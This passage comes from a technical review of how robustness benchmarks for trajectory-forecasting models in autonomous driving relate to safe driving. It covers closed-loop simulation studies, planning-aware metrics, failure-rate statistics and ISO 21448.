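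The cleaned tracks used for comparison also contain errors. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) found unnatural oscillations in the speed and heading of annotated vehicles. Models trained on the paper's own estimated tracks did better than those trained on the annotations, though the test used only six short recordings.

End-to-end systems, which learn detection, tracking and forecasting together, had so far done worse than separate modules, according to *PPT* (2024), although one might expect them to cope best with their own mistakes. *PPT* also notes that it was still unclear how best to handle perception errors.

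Wang and colleagues call for a benchmark that includes detection and tracking errors. Such a benchmark would need to penalize missed agents or count them separately, because an agent that the detector misses has no forecast to score. If the evaluator leaves missed agents out of the average, a worse detector can make the forecasting model look better by removing distant or partly hidden agents, which are often the hardest to predict.

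## Judging what a robustness score says about safe driving

A large forecast error often has no effect on how the car drives, and a small one can lead to a crash, depending on what the planner does with the forecast. Most of the tests so far don't include a planner.

### From a forecast error to a collision

Suppose an AV is driving at 10 m/s, and an oncoming car has just passed it. The model predicts that in three seconds this car will be 2 m short of where it ends up. The error is harmless because the AV is driving away from there.

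Further on, a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. The model predicts that she will stop 0.3 m outside the strip of road the AV is about to cover, but she stops 0.2 m inside it. This error is 0.5 m, yet the AV will hit her if it keeps to its plan. The displacement error for the harmless mistake is four times as large.

Whether the AV hits the pedestrian also depends on the planner. A planner that keeps 1 m away from pedestrians would have moved over anyway. Another might use only the most probable of the six predicted paths for each agent. If a different path is the accurate one, it improves minADE but doesn't help her.

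The next forecast may correct the mistake in time. An AV travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to stop, and a delay of 0.3 s before braking adds 3 m. It can stop if the correction comes when the person ahead is 20 m away, but not when she is 10 m away. Even if it stops in time, the driver behind has to react to the sudden braking.

CausalAgents is further removed from this chain of events because it scores only forecasts of the AV's own path. A model could miss the AV's right turn after a deletion and still forecast every pedestrian well, or the reverse.

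### Letting the forecasts drive a simulated car

Comparing a forecast with a recording is called *open-loop* testing, since the forecast can't change what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, a planner acts on the forecasts, the car moves in a simulator, and the model forecasts again from the new situation.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They used SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with dense traffic that reacts to the AV. They trained the forecasting models on scenes from the same simulator, so a change of dataset can't explain the results. In each experiment, they tested eight models, from constant velocity to the map-based LaneGCN, on 50 driving scenarios each. They used two planners. RVO, the simpler one, treats each forecast as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for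 other road users' reactions.

The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. Safety is measured by how often the AV comes within 1 m of another road user, because DESPOT rarely caused collisions.

Open-loop error had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. With DESPOT, the AV tended to drive better when it used models with higher open-loop error. Error measured during the simulated drives correlated much more strongly with the driving score. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a *dynamics gap*: each model's forecasts change how the AV drives, which changes how other road users move, so each model has to forecast slightly different traffic.

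They report that this gap accounts for 77.0% of the disparity between open-loop error and driving with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages come from changes in the correlation coefficient, 0.77 out of 1.00 for RVO and 1.16 out of 1.65 for DESPOT. If the totals are distances from a perfect correlation of −1, the coefficient moved from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO and from about +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT. With eight models, a coefficient must reach about ±0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is much stronger for RVO. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because scoring several predicted paths instead of one accounts for another 70% for RVO.

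Error measured during the drive also can't replace a test that takes few resources to run, because an evaluator who has that error already has the driving result.

Computing time also mattered. Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation to give DESPOT more time to plan. The table gives driving scores for five of the models (higher is better).

| Model | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
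|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the simulation ran in real time, the two fastest models drove best. Even when it ran at a thirtieth of that speed, the top three of the eight models were ones that forecast a path without any information about other agents, so they would get a perfect score on any test that deletes other agents. This result may reflect the simulated traffic, or DESPOT's own handling of interactions, more than real streets, but it shows that a driving score can also favor a model that ignores other agents.

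### Collisions with perfect forecasts

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested larger models. They trained the models on WOMD, Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Shifts, then used them to drive in a simulator based on a fifth dataset, nuPlan, so this was also a test under distribution shift. They chose 50 interactive 15-second scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the AV did.

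The MPCC planner uses only the most probable path for each agent. RBMPCC prepares separate plans for different predicted paths and delays choosing between them. In the table, the "Mini" models have 74% to 86% fewer parameters than the originals, and the "perfect" forecasts are the recorded futures.

| Forecasts | minADE on nuPlan (m) | minADE in the 50 scenes (m) | Collisions, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC |
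|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.64 | 0.94 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.57 | 0.87 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.57 | 0.88 | 10% | 4% |
| AutoBot | 0.69 | 1.07 | 14% | 8% |

With perfect forecasts, the MPCC planner still collided in six of the 50 scenes. The RBMPCC planner collided in one, and it also had fewer collisions than MPCC with every forecasting model. A collision rate therefore depends on the forecasting model, the planner and the simulated traffic, and an evaluator needs the result with perfect forecasts to judge how much improving the forecasts could reduce collisions.

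Bouzidi and colleagues emphasize that MTR-Mini drove better than the full MTR. With RBMPCC, MTR-Mini had collisions in one scene and the full MTR in four, a difference that could easily be chance. The results support the weaker claim that small differences in open-loop accuracy didn't visibly affect driving. With RBMPCC, driving quality didn't drop until the average error in a scene exceeded about 1.3 m.

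The results also show that a model's average error on a new dataset can be a poor guide to its error in interactive scenes. MTR's minADE rose only 7%, from 0.60 m on its training datasets to 0.64 m on nuPlan, but it was 0.94 m in the 50 interactive scenes. Those scenes are harder, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole increase.

AutoBot had the lowest driving score of these models with both planners, and its forecasts also changed the most from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that *temporal consistency*, or how little forecasts change between moments, matters for MPCC, which may have to replan whenever the most probable path switches. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. The planners may explain the disagreement, since Tran and colleagues used RVO and DESPOT, which controlled only the AV's speed while a separate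 algorithm steered. A robustness benchmark could easily measure consistency, because one new frame is a very small perturbation that should rarely change a forecast much.

### Scores that take the planner into account

Planning-aware metrics are meant to capture some of these effects without a full simulation. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes metrics that give more weight to an agent if errors in its forecast would change the AV's plan. In the earlier example, the oncoming car would get a weight of 0 and the pedestrian a weight of 1, so the weighted error would be 0.5 m, compared with an ordinary average of 1.25 m. The weights should depend on what the agents actually did, because weights based on the forecast would be close to 0 for a pedestrian wrongly predicted to stay well away from the road.

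An evaluator can apply the same idea to deletion tests by giving the planner the forecasts from before and after the deletion and comparing the two plans. The planner should still see the deleted agents, so that only the forecasts change. This would show whether removing a parked car from the forecasting model's input makes the AV brake or only shifts a predicted path that the planner never uses.

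Weighting doesn't guarantee a close match with driving quality. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer with one planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenes. For all three models, scenes with a larger average error tended to have better driving, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. These correlations are across scenes for each model, so they don't show that less accurate models lead to better driving. Faster traffic may both increase errors in metres and raise the efficiency part of the driving score.

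Their alternative, ED-Eva, combines error with the spread of the predicted paths:

score = P · spread − (1 − P) · error,

where P is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. A wide spread therefore counts in the model's favor at a busy junction but hardly matters on an empty road. ED-Eva's correlation with driving was positive for all three models but only 0.18 to 0.27, which corresponds to 3% to 7% of the variation between scenes. There is also a problem of units, because spread is an area in square metres and error is a distance in metres. Unless the two are rescaled first, switching from metres to feet would change the balance between them.

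Scores for planners have done better. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive runs the planner in a simulator with reactive traffic. NAVSIM's score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero, however good the other terms are.

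Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. For plain displacement error, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, but the values in its table give −0.14. Neither of these negative correlations differs significantly from zero.

The 0.90 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Progress alone correlated at 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions, partly because all eight planners scored close to the maximum for avoiding collisions. The driving score also mixes safety with other goals. Under one version of the rules, hitting a vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.60 and each slow-driving penalty multiplies it by 0.70, so two slow-driving penalties lower the score more than one collision does.

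### Why the same score can work within one design

Open-loop error seems more informative about driving when the models compared share a design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) adapted forecasting models of increasing scale to drive along a given route. Closed-loop failures fell as a power law with training compute, much as open-loop error did. The paper concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for driving, and notes that studies finding no such link, including the one by Bouzidi and colleagues, compared different models.

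Other studies partly support this. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that closed-loop results followed a power law as training data grew, but for models that imitate human driving the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that open-loop and closed-loop results scaled differently, although navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data.

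We can therefore probably learn more about driving from a robustness test that compares two versions of MultiPath++ than from one that compares MultiPath++ with Wayformer. But greater scale can improve both open-loop error and driving without one causing the other, so a training trick that improves the benchmark score may leave driving unchanged.

### Turning a failed forecast into a driving test

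When a model fails a robustness test, an evaluator can start a closed-loop simulation from that scene. The car drives through the scene twice, once with normal input to the forecasting model and once with the non-causal agents removed from that input. The agents remain on the simulated road both times. If the simulator is otherwise deterministic, any extra braking or smaller gap comes from the model's reliance on those agents.

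Simulating the other road users is the hard part. If they replay a recording, a car behind the AV can drive into it when the AV slows down more than it did in the recording. A simple car-following rule prevents this but leaves out much of what real drivers do. *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) lists newer options, such as nuPlan-R, which replaces the replayed traffic with learned agents that react, and ReactSim-Bench, which tests whether simulated agents react properly. But a learned traffic simulator is itself a kind of forecasting model, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the model it tests.

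*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) found no benchmark that tests repeated replanning by models that predict several paths and are not given a route. It builds one in which the AV follows its own predicted path, and varies the time between forecasts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measures collisions and distance from the recorded path every half second for six seconds, which shows when a car begins to drift.

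CausalAgents is more directly relevant to these systems because the AV drives the path that the model forecasts for it. If deleting a row of parked cars removes a right turn from the forecast, the AV may miss the turn. Running the CausalAgents deletions in such a test would show how often this happens and whether the next forecast corrects the error.

### How little 114 hours can prove

Serious failures need to be very rare, and benchmarks contain too little driving to measure rare events. The 45,000 scenes in ControlledShifts last 9.1 seconds each, about 114 hours in total. Suppose a car drove through all of them without a single failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is

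e^(−114λ).

Even a perfect result, with no failures in 114 hours, can't rule out an average of one failure every 38 hours with 95% confidence. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in 114 hours is e^(−114λ), which equals 5% when λ is about 3/114, or 0.026 per hour.

The actual bound is weaker because WOMD's scenes overlap. The labeled validation set has roughly 15,000 segments of 20 seconds, or 83 hours of non-overlapping driving, which changes the bound to one failure every 28 hours.

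Counting hours also overstates the coverage of a forecasting benchmark, which tests only one moment per scene. Even with no failures in 45,000 forecasts, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 15,000. A car that makes ten forecasts a second makes 15,000 in 25 minutes, although consecutive forecasts are far from independent.

A company would need to drive about three million hours without a failure to show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million hours. That is 26,000 times as much driving as in the ControlledShifts pool. WOMD helps somewhat because it deliberately selects difficult encounters, so an hour of its scenes probably contains more risk than an ordinary hour. But the company would need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs on the road to convert the result into a failure rate for normal driving.

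Even before any agents were deleted, the best models in CausalAgents missed the AV's path in about 6% of scenes. Cars don't crash after 6% of their forecasts, so a miss rate can't stand in for a crash rate, and evaluators have to measure how the two are related.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a forecasting model may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian's intention. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor circuit.

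ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly to show that the risk is acceptable, but they need other evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. Under the standard, they are expected to set criteria for acceptable risk, derive validation targets, and justify why their road tests and simulations represent the intended use. They also continue monitoring after release, because some hazards will only appear then.

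The Good–Turing method from statistics can estimate how often driving will produce new kinds of hazardous situation. Suppose 50 kinds occurred exactly once in 10,000 hours of representative driving. The estimated rate of meeting a new kind is then 50 per 10,000 hours, or one every 200 hours. A fixed benchmark can't supply this estimate because it uses a chosen set of scenes instead of continuing to sample new ones from the road.

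Robustness benchmarks can still help with another part of the standard, the search for *triggering conditions*, which are features of a scene that set off unsafe behavior. If predictions repeatedly fail when a row of parked cars is missing, developers can add that condition to their list of known hazards, look for it on real streets and test the whole car there. Held-out splits such as EgoSafeShift show how much worse a model gets on a kind of scene it hasn't trained on. But the evaluator chose that kind of scene, so the result doesn't estimate how the model would handle situations nobody anticipated.

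### Using the tests for screening

These benchmarks are most useful early in development. A team can run every new version of a model on the same scenes without a planner or simulator, and a deletion test points to a specific weakness. Closed-loop tests in CARLA take hours per model, according to Wang, Jiang and colleagues, and the results vary between runs, so it makes sense to reject bad versions before running those tests.

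A good benchmark score is poor evidence that a car is safe, because the test leaves out the planner and the recorded road users can't respond to the AV. Even the measures that sound closest to safety can mislead. In ControlledShifts, collision rates fell while forecasts got worse, and in CausalAgents, the overlap rate barely changed after the deletions. Roelofs and colleagues don't claim that their benchmark shows a car is safe. They conclude that current forecasting models may not be reliable enough on their own and that developers need to think carefully about combining them with components that don't rely on learning.

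Bad scores need checking too, since a 2 m error may be harmless. A reasonable procedure is to run closed-loop tests on every scene the benchmark flags and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to find dangerous scenes that the benchmark misses. Suppose the benchmark flags 2,000 of 45,000 scenes, and the car then drives through 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged scenes without a collision. With 95% confidence, collisions could still occur in up to 0.3% of the unflagged scenes, or about 130 scenes.
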